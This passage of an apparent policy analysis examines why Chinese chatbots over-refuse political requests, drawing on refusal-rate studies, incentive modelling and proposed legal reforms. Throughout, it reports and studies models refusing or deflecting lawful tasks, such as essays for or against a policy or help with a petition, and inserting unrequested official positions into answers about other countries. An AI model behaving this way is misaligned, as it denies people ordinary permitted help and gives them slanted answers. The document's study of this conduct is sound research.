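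Counting refusals also misses cases where a model withholds information by giving a false answer. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu assessed. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu count such answers as a sign of censorship but acknowledge that models also invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training data.

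Most of the questions concern people and events that the state has tried to suppress. Pan and Xu took them from lists of topics censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. A company that refuses to discuss them is probably doing what officials want, so the study provides little evidence of over-censorship measured against officials' wishes. It is less clear whether the refusals go beyond the wording of the law, as with the question about term limits.

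Most of these refusals would count as false under the standard's refusal rule, because a request for basic facts is not obviously extreme. But the rule's first version dates from February 2024, so the three Chinese models from 2023 cannot have broken it when they came out. Only DeepSeek's 36% is fair evidence of breaking the rule.

The most useful comparison is with 30 questions that Pan and Xu considered less sensitive. Their subjects include Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the Politburo, the law against domestic violence and even the CAC's 2020 provisions on online content. Pan and Xu used Baidu's censored search engine to check that information about each subject was available in China. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often than the more sensitive ones, so they were not simply avoiding politics.

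Pan and Xu take this as evidence against explanations based on technology, consumer demand or the make-up of the training data. It is weaker evidence against the third explanation than against the first two. Censors leave plenty of text online about Mao and domestic violence law but very little about dissidents, so a model trained on censored text might also handle the 30 questions better than the other 115.

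ChatGLM provides the study's only before-and-after evidence. The version that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far fewer questions than the Chinese models released afterwards. This is consistent with the Measures making companies more cautious. But ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may have made its developers less restrictive. Developers also had reason to be careful before August, since ChatYuan had gone offline in February and the CAC had published the draft Measures in April. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

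### The same request in Lyon and Guangzhou

Liu and colleagues addressed the problem of specially chosen topics by changing only where each request was set. They wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen about 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage. Each request came in three versions, set in Chinese cities, a foreign democracy and invented towns. Half asked for help organising a peaceful, lawful activity such as a petition or strike, and half for help researching and writing an argument alone. Within each half, equal numbers supported and opposed the government's policy.

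The team sent these in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones and two small models with downloadable weights.

| Setting | Refused by the four Chinese models | Refused by the four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, wrote a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the team changed the city names to Chinese ones, Kimi refused and directed the user to official channels. AI reviewers classified the replies, but people who checked a sample of 480 found a similar gap between China (77%) and foreign countries (22%).

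The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse if a request involved organising other people, even in support of the government. These figures combine all three settings:

| Request | Supports the policy | Opposes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Write an argument alone | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Organise others | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The 42% refusal rate for solo criticism understates how strict the models were about China, because it includes criticism of foreign and imaginary governments. The other totals show that the models refused at least 74% of requests to write criticism of a Chinese policy. The four models received 288 requests set in China, 72 of each of the four kinds in the table, and refused 248. Across all settings they refused only 51 requests to write in support of a policy, so at most 51 of the 248 were of that kind. Even if they also refused all 144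 requests to organise people in China, at least 53 refusals remain for the 72 requests to write criticism.

More surprisingly, the same arithmetic shows that the models refused at least 44% of requests to write in *support* of Chinese government policy. Even if they refused all 216 requests of the other three kinds that were set in China, at least 32 of their refusals must have been among the 72 requests to support the government's position.

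The wording of some requests may have raised these numbers. For at least three of the 18 policies, the solo request asked for a "strike brief", an odd phrase that a model or keyword filter could mistake for a request to plan a strike. But those three policies account for only 12 of the 72 requests of each kind about China. Even if the models refused all 12 of those requests for criticism, they still refused at least 41 of the other 60, or 68%.

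Refusal rates differed considerably between companies. Doubao refused 98.6% of the requests about China and 61.1% of those about foreign democracies, while Kimi refused 84.7% and 11.1%. DeepSeek refused requests for help with solo writing about as often as requests for help with organising. In tests by Ablove and colleagues a year earlier, Doubao had visibly blocked fewer prompts than any other service. Those prompts were mostly questions rather than requests for help, and a model may answer questions freely while refusing to help, so a ranking of companies by strictness depends on what researchers ask.

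### What the three baselines say about these refusals

Article 4 of the Interim Measures does not ban an essay in favour of a minimum-wage policy. An essay against such a policy could break Article 4 only under a loosely worded item, such as the one on harm to the nation's image. It is less clear whether Article 4 allows help with organising. The requests describe every activity as lawful and peaceful, but a provider might doubt this in China, where a demonstration needs police permission.

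The refusal rule protects the essays on both sides, since neither is obviously extreme and neither obviously induces illegal content. It probably protects the request for a petition too. But these are all requests for help with a task, and a provider could argue that the rule covers only questions.

The refusals only partly match what officials appear to want. Refusing to help people organise, even in support of the government, fits what King and colleagues found on social media, where censors removed praise for the handling of a protest about as often as criticism of it. Refusing to help someone criticise policy alone goes further than those censors did, since they left up much ordinary criticism of policy. It is hard to think of any official preference served by refusing to help a citizen defend the pension reform.

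### Refusing in English, deflecting in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising raised the refusal rate by 29 percentage points, close to the 27 points in English. But the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about foreign countries was only 18 points, compared with 62 in English. The models may have refused fewer requests about China, more about other countries, or both.

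Part of the change came from deflection. In Chinese, the models hedged heavily or gave only part of the requested help, without openly refusing, in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as withholding raises the gap in Chinese to 32 points. That count may still miss some evasive answers, and the coding of the Chinese replies was preliminary. A researcher who tested only in Chinese and counted only open refusals would substantially underestimate how differently the models treat China.

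Deflection suits a provider that has to meet the national standard, because a hedged reply may count as an answer under it. This would explain why the models deflect more in the language Chinese officials are most likely to test them in. But this is a guess, because the standard's question banks have to cover every language a service supports.

Other models also differ in how they withhold information. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures. Baidu's model rarely refused to describe Chinese figures, but its answers more often left out facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The finding about omissions is tentative because only a few of the Chinese figures had any facts that met this 80% threshold.

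### Answers about Australia that turn into answers about China

A company might also withhold information about countries that Chinese law has no obvious reason to protect. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, tested for this with 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, including Taiwan. The questions ranged from national cuisine to human rights. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and its hopes for "a shared future for mankind".

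The study scored each answer from 0 to 3 for unnecessary material about China. A score of 2 meant that such material had substantially displaced the country in the question, and 3 that the answer barely mentioned that country. Leaving Taiwan aside, these are the shares scoring 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
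| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

These averages are worse than the models' usual behaviour because they cover only the ten worst topics. Across all 40 topics, just under a tenth of the English answers scored 2 or 3, and the models answered questions about food, geography and most economic subjects without trouble. Taiwan was an exception. Official positions dominated 81% of the answers about it, and when asked about Taiwanese cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is part of China.

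The measurements are also open to doubt. CEIAS used Claude, an American model, to score the answers, and asked each model each question only once per language. It sent the questions through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various hosting companies. Those companies may add their own instructions or run modified versions of a model, so the answers may differ from what the developers' own customers see.

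Nothing in Article 4 covers an ordinary answer about how Estonia treats its political opposition, so the law did not require these models to avoid giving one. A question about another country's Taiwan policy is closer to the ban on inciting separatism, but describing that policy is not incitement. The refusal rule protects both questions, though a provider could again claim that reciting an official position is a way of answering. Officials may well like to see Beijing's view of Taiwan in every answer, but they have much less to gain from hiding Australia's view of the world from someone who asked for it.

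The Bratislava study and the study by Liu and colleagues counted different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the Bratislava study, the topic mattered and the country hardly did, while the models in Liu and colleagues' study treated China very differently from other countries. A model can readily discuss a French petition and still answer with slogans when the words "human rights" appear. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment by Naseh and colleagues, a few patriotic answers about Taiwan changed a model's answers on other subjects.

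CEIAS plausibly attributes the slogans to Chinese regulation, which gives providers reason to train their models to recognise sensitive topics. But Qwen inserted official positions much less often than Kimi, even though their developers work under the same rules. The rules may encourage such training without determining how far its effects extend.

### Could it be ordinary safety training?

Developers everywhere train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a lot of this training may make a model refuse harmless ones too. This general caution cannot explain most of the gap, because it should apply about equally to questions about a strike in Lyon and one in Guangzhou, and Chinese models are not equally cautious about the two.

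Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence against it in *InfoOps Bench*. They asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting various claims. All the Chinese models except GLM 5.2 were 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to promote factually grounded claims critical of China than comparable benign ones. They were therefore quite willing to write about politics. The comparison would be stronger if the control claims had criticised another country, because some models may be reluctant to write criticism of any kind.

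But a milder version of the safety explanation is still plausible. In Liu and colleagues' test, American models, whose developers are not accountable to the CAC for the models' output, refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Their refusal rate was also about 14 points higher when a request involved organising.

The same thing happened in a larger test of mostly American models. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers for the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities, including China, and 14% of requests about five freer places.

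| Model | Restrictive countries | Freer places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's models do not stand out here. The test used versions hosted on American cloud services with the hosts' extra filters switched off, so it measured the models without DeepSeek's own keyword checks. Most models in the test were also more reluctant to write a flyer than a poem, so greater reluctance to help with organising is not limited to companies that fear Chinese regulators.

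The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. Refusals from American models often included a warning that a flyer might put people at risk or break local law, but a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence. Developers may have trained their models to protect users from arrest, which would make the models more likely to refuse requests about Saudi Arabia than about Chile. Chinese models could have learned the same caution.

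The gap between China and foreign countries was 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones. If whatever causes the American models' gap affects the Chinese models equally, something else accounts for the remaining 39 points or so. That assumption may be wrong, and with only four models on each side, 39 points is a rough estimate.

Some models made outside China also refuse more often when asked about people from their own country. Noels and colleagues found that two Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia, and that Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Russian companies also face political pressure, but Google does not need a state licence for Gemini to describe American politicians. It may worry about complaints and bad publicity at home.

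Simple comparisons of national averages cannot settle the question. Liu and colleagues also gave the models 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses such as rigging an election, and 58 about other harms of similar severity. Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and 100% of the others, while American models refused 64.7% and 94.3%. The gap between the two groups was therefore 18.4 points wider on the political requests. But of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, 17 produce a difference at least that large (p = 0.243), and leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini removes the difference. Even a reliable difference would not be evidence of over-censorship, because a model can reasonably refuse to help rig an election.

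### What censored training data can explain

Chinese models are trained partly on text from the Chinese internet, from which censors have removed material for decades. This could leave the models with little information about some subjects and a tendency to reproduce official language about others.

There is good experimental evidence that training on Chinese state-scripted news changes what a model says, even without a threat from a regulator. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), an article in Fortune, describes a study in *Nature* that gave an American model, Llama 2, extra training on such news. After 6,400 examples, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as a democracy, while the original called it an autocracy. Commercial American models also gave more favourable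 answers in Chinese than in English.

This makes training data a serious explanation for the slogans in the Bratislava study, especially since three of the four models used them much more in Mandarin. But liability might produce the same difference, because a provider's Chinese customers and inspectors mostly write in Mandarin. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found the opposite pattern in a small test, where DeepSeek's chat model gave acceptable answers to five of ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese but only one in English. That result is hard to compare with the others because the Chinese questions used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, and the author, a member of Taiwan's legislature, marked the answers himself.

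Training data explains refusals less well. Kimi told the user in Canada how to organise a petition, so it had that information. A model that lacked information about Guangzhou's minimum wage might write a poor essay, but that gap would not explain a refusal to write one. Qiu and colleagues' audit of DeepSeek also found material in the model's reasoning that its answers left out.

The effect of language also suggests that censored training data contributes to the refusals but doesn't account for most of them. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored text played some part, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) likewise found that the language of the question and the model's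 country of origin had independent effects in models that interpret images.

### Can the models tell criticism from organising?

A model might refuse harmless criticism because it cannot tell the criticism from a call to protest. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese, but asked them only to judge whether each request involved mobilising people. Three of the models correctly labelled solo political writing as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time and made almost no mistakes about requests to organise.

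Across all settings, those three models nevertheless refused about a fifth of the requests they had themselves labelled non-mobilising. DeepSeek refused 35% and Kimi 8%. The labels came from the Chinese version of the test and the refusals from the English one, so the figures are provisional.

Doubao, by contrast, refused even to label 61 of the 72 items about organising political activity in China, but labelled every item about harmless community events such as book drives. These results don't show whether it could draw the distinction.

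The labelling test therefore makes it less likely that three of the models are too crude to see the difference. But "correctly" means only that the models agreed with the researchers' own classification, and the test covers only the distinction between expressing a view and mobilising people. A provider that fears punishment has to make a different distinction, between criticism that officials will tolerate and criticism that they won't. Nobody has shown that a model, or the people who train it, can do that reliably. If they can't, the provider has the uncertainty about p that the decision rule requires for large-scale over-refusal.

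### Caution or obedience

Two explanations that directly involve the state remain. A provider may refuse more than officials want because it fears being punished for guessing wrong, or it may correctly understand what they want and refuse accordingly. Both explanations depend on the state's power to punish, but unpredictable penalties cause over-censorship only in the first.

Much of the evidence is consistent with obedience to the state. The Chinese models refused most on subjects that the state suppresses elsewhere, and answered many questions about leaders and laws that Chinese media discuss openly. Their tendency to refuse questions about organising, whatever its purpose, resembles the priorities of human censors. Officials have also shown that they want companies to block more than the law requires. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of its 2025 campaign, which credited companies with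 more accurately blocking "politically sensitive" content, a category that does not appear in Article 4.

Obedience to officials' wishes is a less convincing explanation where refusing serves no visible official purpose. At least 44% of requests for help arguing for a policy failed, which does not benefit officials who want people to support that policy. Obedience also does not easily explain the differences between companies. If they had all correctly understood the same wishes, Doubao would not refuse requests about foreign democracies more than five times as often as Kimi. Officials may have given the companies different private orders, but they have no obvious reason to tell ByteDance, which makes Doubao, in particular to avoid French pension politics.

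Precaution explains both findings more easily. A company that can't predict which political essay will cause trouble may restrict all essays about Chinese policy, including favourable ones, and each company will choose its own safety margin. Refusing also loses little revenue, since few people pay for a chatbot to write about the pension reform. But precaution doesn't easily explain the refusals in the main experiment, which was in English, because a provider has little to fear from the CAC when a foreigner asks for an essay. Explaining them requires the further assumption that companies find it cheaper to train a single model for everyone. That is plausible, but the motive would then be cost rather than fear.

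On this evidence, precaution and obedience are the main possible explanations for the refusals about China, though safety training and censored data probably contribute. Precaution better explains refusals that seem to help nobody, while obedience better explains refusals to help people organise. Either could explain refusals involving ordinary criticism of the government.

None of the three studies shows which explanation is right, because none compares the same company under weaker and stronger liability. The amended Cybersecurity Law makes that comparison possible, because it raised the penalties on 1 January 2026 while the content rules in Article 4 stayed the same. Anyone with saved answers from 2025 could ask the same companies' services the same questions again. If fear of penalties drives over-censorship, false refusals should have become more common since the increase, most of all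 on subjects where the rules are vague. A company that was only carrying out clear instructions would have had no reason to change its answers when the penalties rose. New models and private orders would complicate the comparison.

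## What limits over-censorship, and which legal changes might reduce it

Under the decision rule, a provider refuses a question when p, the chance that officials object to the answer, is above (B + R)/(B + L). L is the provider's loss if they object, B its gain from an acceptable answer, and R its loss from refusing. The higher fines of 2026 changed only L. A provider will answer more questions if it gains more from acceptable answers, loses more by refusing, faces lower penalties, or has clearer guidance from officials on what they accept.

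### Users and business customers

Qi warned in 2023 that content controls might weaken Chinese models and drive users to foreign chatbots, which would reduce Chinese providers' revenue. This has not happened on a large scale. Woo reports in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) that major American models are mostly unavailable in China and that Chinese models do well in international rankings. A user in Shanghai who gets a refusal can easily switch only to another provider under the same rules, so R is probably small in China. It should be larger in Seoul, where American chatbots are available. But Ablove and colleagues found the same filtering there, so the risk of losing foreign users had evidently not persuaded companies to run a separate filter for them.

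Business customers give a provider more reason to answer. A bank that pays for analysis of annual reports needs the provider to read all of them, including one that quotes a speech by Xi. In the invented example of 10,000 questions, a provider with L at 99 and B at 1 refused any question with a risk above 1%. If B were 10, the threshold would be about 9% (10/109), and the provider would answer the 900 questions with a 3% risk.

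The provider may also face less liability for this work. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence* interprets the Interim Measures as exempting business applications that do not directly serve the public. But Abiri and Huang (2023) argue in *A Red Flag?* that "the public" in Chinese law can include companies, as long as the customers are not fixed in advance. On that reading, a private system for one bank is exempt, but a programming interface open to any company is not.

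Even so, businesses are unlikely to put much pressure on providers over political censorship. Chinese models refused only 0.08% of attempts in Spörer's financial test, and few companies need a chatbot for political tasks such as drafting a petition.

### A competitive industry

Some officials hesitate to regulate chatbots too much in case China falls to "second-tier status" behind the United States, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Semafor relied on the Wall Street Journal, where Woo attributes this worry to people familiar with the government's thinking. The Journal describes authorities weighing the risk that too much regulation could extinguish innovation against the risk that chatbots could lead people to question Party rule. It does not describe two opposing camps. Authorities have added AI to the National Emergency Response Plan,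 alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The agencies did not comment, so it is unclear who wants less censorship or which rules they would relax.

Officials' desire for a strong AI industry limits over-censorship only where refusals make Chinese companies less competitive. A model can be excellent at coding and still refuse to discuss presidential term limits, so officials can have both strong models and strict political censorship.

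There is better evidence that officials relax the rules when they think China is behind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made Chinese AI look backward while the economy was also slowing. After the CAC published its strict draft of the Interim Measures, Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final text included many of the suggestions. The state planning agency, whose main concern is economic growth, signed it second, after the CAC. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang called for "a relaxed environment" for the industry, according to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024).

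The Carnegie Endowment also points to faster approvals. The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Because the Measures took effect only in August 2023, the monthly rate rose less sharply, from about 14 to 20. Approvals may have sped up because providers learned what to refuse in order to pass, rather than because officials tolerated freer answers.

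Officials may also consider chatbots less dangerous than social media. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that an accidental answer about Taiwan to one user threatens the Party's control less than a viral post does. If regulators think this way, L is lower for chatbots than the maximum fines imply.

By 2025, however, the success of DeepSeek's R1 had restored leaders' confidence, which should lead to tighter control if the cycle holds. The higher fines and the rules on AI companions fit that pattern. Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) reports that analysts saw a similar shift in a Politburo meeting on the "governance of the Internet ecosystem". But officials again narrowed the companion rules between the draft and the final text, so consultation can still soften a rule when leaders are confident.

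Abiri and Huang argue instead that Chinese regulators may have intended the Interim Measures to slow generative AI down, mainly for political reasons. If so, regulators would have accepted some loss of usefulness.

The state also loses information when criticism disappears, since a citizen may never write a petition if a chatbot refuses to help. But the provider doesn't bear this loss, so the loss doesn't affect its decision unless officials give it a reason to refuse less. Officials may not even notice the loss, because they can't count petitions that people never wrote.

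### Why hold providers responsible at all?

Abolishing liability would remove the incentive to over-censor, but it would also remove duties that protect people. Those duties are easiest to defend where a provider can prevent harm more easily than the victim can. A single age check or restriction on voice cloning protects every user of a service. Without such measures, each parent or target of fraud would have to guard against the harm alone, often without knowing that AI was involved.

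Chinese officials can point to real problems with AI services. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. According to Ma's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), the CAC proposed rules on digital humans in April 2026 because face-swapping and voice cloning had become too widespread for ordinary enforcement to handle. The draft rules on companions made providers primarily responsible for safety, including preventing telecoms fraud (Mondaq's *China Issues Draft Rules On Interactive AI Services*). The draft cyberbullying law also covers AI-enabled abuse (AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse*, 2026).

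Such duties may have made Chinese chatbots safer. Researchers outside China told the Wall Street Journal that these chatbots often produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, said that in English they can be easier to trick into giving dangerous information than American chatbots are. Families in the United States are also trying to hold providers responsible for harm to vulnerable users. The Straits Times notes that some have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly fostered emotional dependence and in some cases led to suicide.

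The argument is weaker for defamation, because the victim knows better than the provider whether a statement is false. But once the victim complains, the provider can block the statement for everyone, which is a good reason for liability to begin when the provider is notified.

The case for holding providers liable is weakest for political answers. A provider has no special knowledge of which remarks about a leader officials will tolerate, but officials could tell it. If responsibility should fall on whoever can most easily prevent a problem, officials should do more to resolve the uncertainty. Reforms could therefore keep the duties on fraud and child safety while changing how the law treats lawful political content.

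| Legal change | Status | Term it mainly alters |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on setting penalties | In force since August 2025 | L, especially its spread |
| Lighter penalties for correction or lack of fault | In the Cybersecurity Law since January 2026 | L |
| Safe harbour | Partly in force for private claims, with wider versions proposed | L |
| Published refusal criteria | General rule only | p |
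| Independent question banks | Possible, but not required | R |
| Penalties for false refusals | None specific to AI | R |

### Guidance on setting penalties

On 26 June 2025 the CAC issued rules on how its offices should choose penalties. MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025) lists five levels, from no penalty to an aggravated penalty. Officials must consider the nature and consequences of a violation, the company's fault and the social impact. Cooperation or a minor first offence can reduce the penalty, while repeat offences can increase it. Offices must calculate fines proportionally within set ranges and explain their reasons to the company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted regulations* (2025).

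These rules should make L easier to predict, which helps a company that is risk-averse or fears closure. A provider that cares only about averages will answer more questions only if the average penalty falls, perhaps by a lot. In the invented example, L would have to drop from 99 to about 32 before the provider would answer the questions that carry a 3% risk.

The benefit is limited because social impact still affects the penalty, so a widely shared screenshot could increase it. Local offices may also adapt the benchmarks to their own regions.

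More importantly, the guidance explains how officials will punish violations but not what counts as a violation. In September 2025, nearly two months after the guidance took effect, the CAC announced a penalty against Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, for "harmful information" on its main trending list. The announcement referred to "problematic items", as quoted in Jiang (2025), *China's cyberspace regulator penalizes Toutiao for presenting 'harmful information'*. Toutiao may have received a fuller explanation privately, but other companies could have learned little from that phrase.

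Much enforcement may also fall outside the guidance. In 2025 regulators in Changsha held 259 enforcement interviews but penalised only 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. If other cities are similar, a company is far more likely to be called to an interview than fined, and it can't tell from penalty levels what officials will demand in that interview.

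### Credit for correction and lack of fault

Abiri and Huang criticise the Interim Measures for not exempting providers that took enough care. They add that when Chinese law requires "effective" measures, authorities often judge those measures by their results. A provider judged this way has reason to adopt the most thorough prevention it can.

Article 73 of the amended Cybersecurity Law partly addresses this problem by applying the provisions for lighter or waived penalties in China's general law on administrative penalties to violations of the Cybersecurity Law. A&O Shearman's *Key Amendments To China's Cybersecurity Law* (2025) advises companies that prompt correction and evidence that they were not at fault can meaningfully reduce a sanction. This lowers L for a well-run provider.

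But the same amendments raised the maximum fine. Experts quoted by CCTV News (央视新闻) praised the combination of higher fines and graded penalties for showing platforms that a violation costs them far more than it earns. In the decision rule, this makes L much larger than B, which is one of the conditions for large-scale over-refusal.

Giving companies credit for correcting answers quickly may also lead to new refusals. The fastest way to correct an answer about term limits is to block the phrase "term limits", which blocks harmless answers too. A company that wants to prove it was careful will show officials its records of filtering and review. Unless officials also ask how many lawful answers the company blocked, they will treat heavier filtering as evidence of greater care.

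### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Chinese scholars have proposed several for AI, including one in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft that circulated among legal scholars. Under Article 87, a person whose rights are infringed by someone using an AI service can notify the provider, which must act promptly or share liability for the additional damage. The provider is also liable if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing.

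This would not protect a provider from regulators. The Supreme People's Court has since adopted a similar notice rule for reputation and privacy. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes a later academic proposal to strengthen the safe harbour, also for infringement. A provider worried about political answers would gain little from either.

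Article 93 of the draft by Zhang and colleagues would do more by letting regulators reduce or waive penalties for a company that has an effective compliance system, cooperates with them and corrects its mistakes. Article 66 would also allow relief from liability during supervised trials. But Article 82 would raise the maximum fine to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, so a provider that failed to qualify for relief could be much worse off than it is now.

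A safe harbour that depends on diligence can even increase refusals. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, if L is 20, the provider refuses only the 100 riskiest. It answers the 900 with a 3% risk because it expects to gain 333 from them (873 acceptable answers minus 27 penalties of 20). If officials offered to halve all its penalties on condition that it also blocked those 900, it would block them. It would still expect 45 objections to its answers to the ordinary questions, and cutting each penalty from 20 to 10 would save it 450, which is more than the 333 it would give up. If officials halved its penalties unconditionally, it would keep answering the 900.

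Some proposals tie protection to filtering. Wang and Gu (2026), in *Typological Reconstruction of Safe Harbor Rules for Generative AI Service Providers*, would add duties to warn users and promptly block content when an output only slightly changes what the user typed, because the risk of infringement is high. Huang and Yang (2024), in a Chinese article on copyright, include filtering on request among their conditions. These duties make sense for copyright because a rights holder can identify the copied work. A similar condition for political content would leave the provider guessing what to filter.

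A more promising idea comes from civil damages. Xu (2025), a legal scholar in Shanghai, argues that damages against AI providers should be low because an answer normally reaches few people, and that they should exclude harm from later spread. If regulators adopted the same principle, they would penalize a provider for what its model wrote but not for how widely someone shared it. Officials might object that they want to prevent that spread, but they can already act against the person who shares the answer.

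None of these changes is imminent. In its 2026 work plan, the State Council promises to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but the plan's list of 14 draft laws to submit to the legislature does not include an AI law (National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026)).

### Published refusal criteria

Publishing what a model must refuse would lower p for harmless questions, an uncertainty that the penalty reforms do not change. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* recommends that Chinese law combine clear limits with "transparent compliance pathways". Officials could publish pairs of similar questions about term limits, one that a model should answer and one it should refuse, with reasons. They could possibly do this through Article 64 of the draft law by Zhang and colleagues, under which the state would create a regularly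 updated dataset for testing AI and open the testing platform to companies. A provider could then find most of its mistakes before an inspection.

The main danger of clearer rules is that they would forbid more. At present, the national standard's refusal rule protects questions whose status is unclear. An official who had to classify questions about term limits one by one might decide that refusing them all was safest for his career. Those refusals would no longer count as over-censorship, because they would comply with a written rule, but users would get no more answers than before.

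The state also has reasons to prefer vagueness. As with social media, publishing a list of banned subjects would draw attention to what the state wants people to forget. Vague rules also let officials change what they prohibit after a scandal without amending the rules. Officials could avoid some of these problems by giving the criteria only to providers, but leaks would be likely, and outsiders could not check whether a refusal was justified.

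More detailed rules don't guarantee that companies will restrict less either. The measures on human-like AI listed exempt services, yet ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew study helpers along with virtual lovers. Criteria would need to be clear for borderline cases as well as easy ones.

### Independent question banks

Providers can currently write their own test questions, and the 5% ceiling on false refusals applies to the entire sample, so a provider can pass while refusing a whole subject. An outside body could write the questions, keep some secret and set a false-refusal limit for each of the 13 subjects. A provider that refused everything about China's political system would then fail, so R would rise for the questions it most wants to avoid.

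The limit would need to allow for chance. With 20 questions per subject, a 5% limit permits only one refusal. A model that has a 5% chance of refusing any harmless question would exceed the limit on at least one of the 13 subjects about 98% of the time. Allowing four refusals per subject would cut that to about 3%, while still catching a model that refused all 20 questions on a subject.

Independent assessors may be hard to find. The obvious candidates are state institutes, whose staff also have reasons to avoid writing questions about Xi. If they wrote only easy questions, such as ones about ancient dynasties, the assessment would test very little. Assessors would also have to judge whether answers were useful, since a model could otherwise pass by reciting official positions.

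### Penalties for false refusals

Regulators could also fine a provider that persistently refuses lawful questions, or delay its next filing. Either would raise R directly. But if penalties for bad answers are severe, R has to be large too. With L at 1,980, a provider would answer ordinary questions with a 0.5% risk only if it lost about nine times the value of an answer each time it refused.

Punishing both wrongful refusals and wrongful answers would be hard on small companies, which would be fined for guessing wrong in either direction. Some might stop offering a general chatbot. A penalty for refusing would also encourage deflection, because a company could avoid both fines by having its model reply with a paragraph of official policy. Some caution is also worth keeping, and a company shouldn't have to fear a fine because its model responded cautiously to a question about suicide methods.

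For penalties on refusals to work, regulators would also have to want the questions answered. None of the known cases against Chinese AI services concerned a refusal, and an official who punished a company for refusing to discuss Xi might share the blame for what its model later said about him. Such penalties are more plausible for subjects that officials want people to discuss, such as the pension reform.
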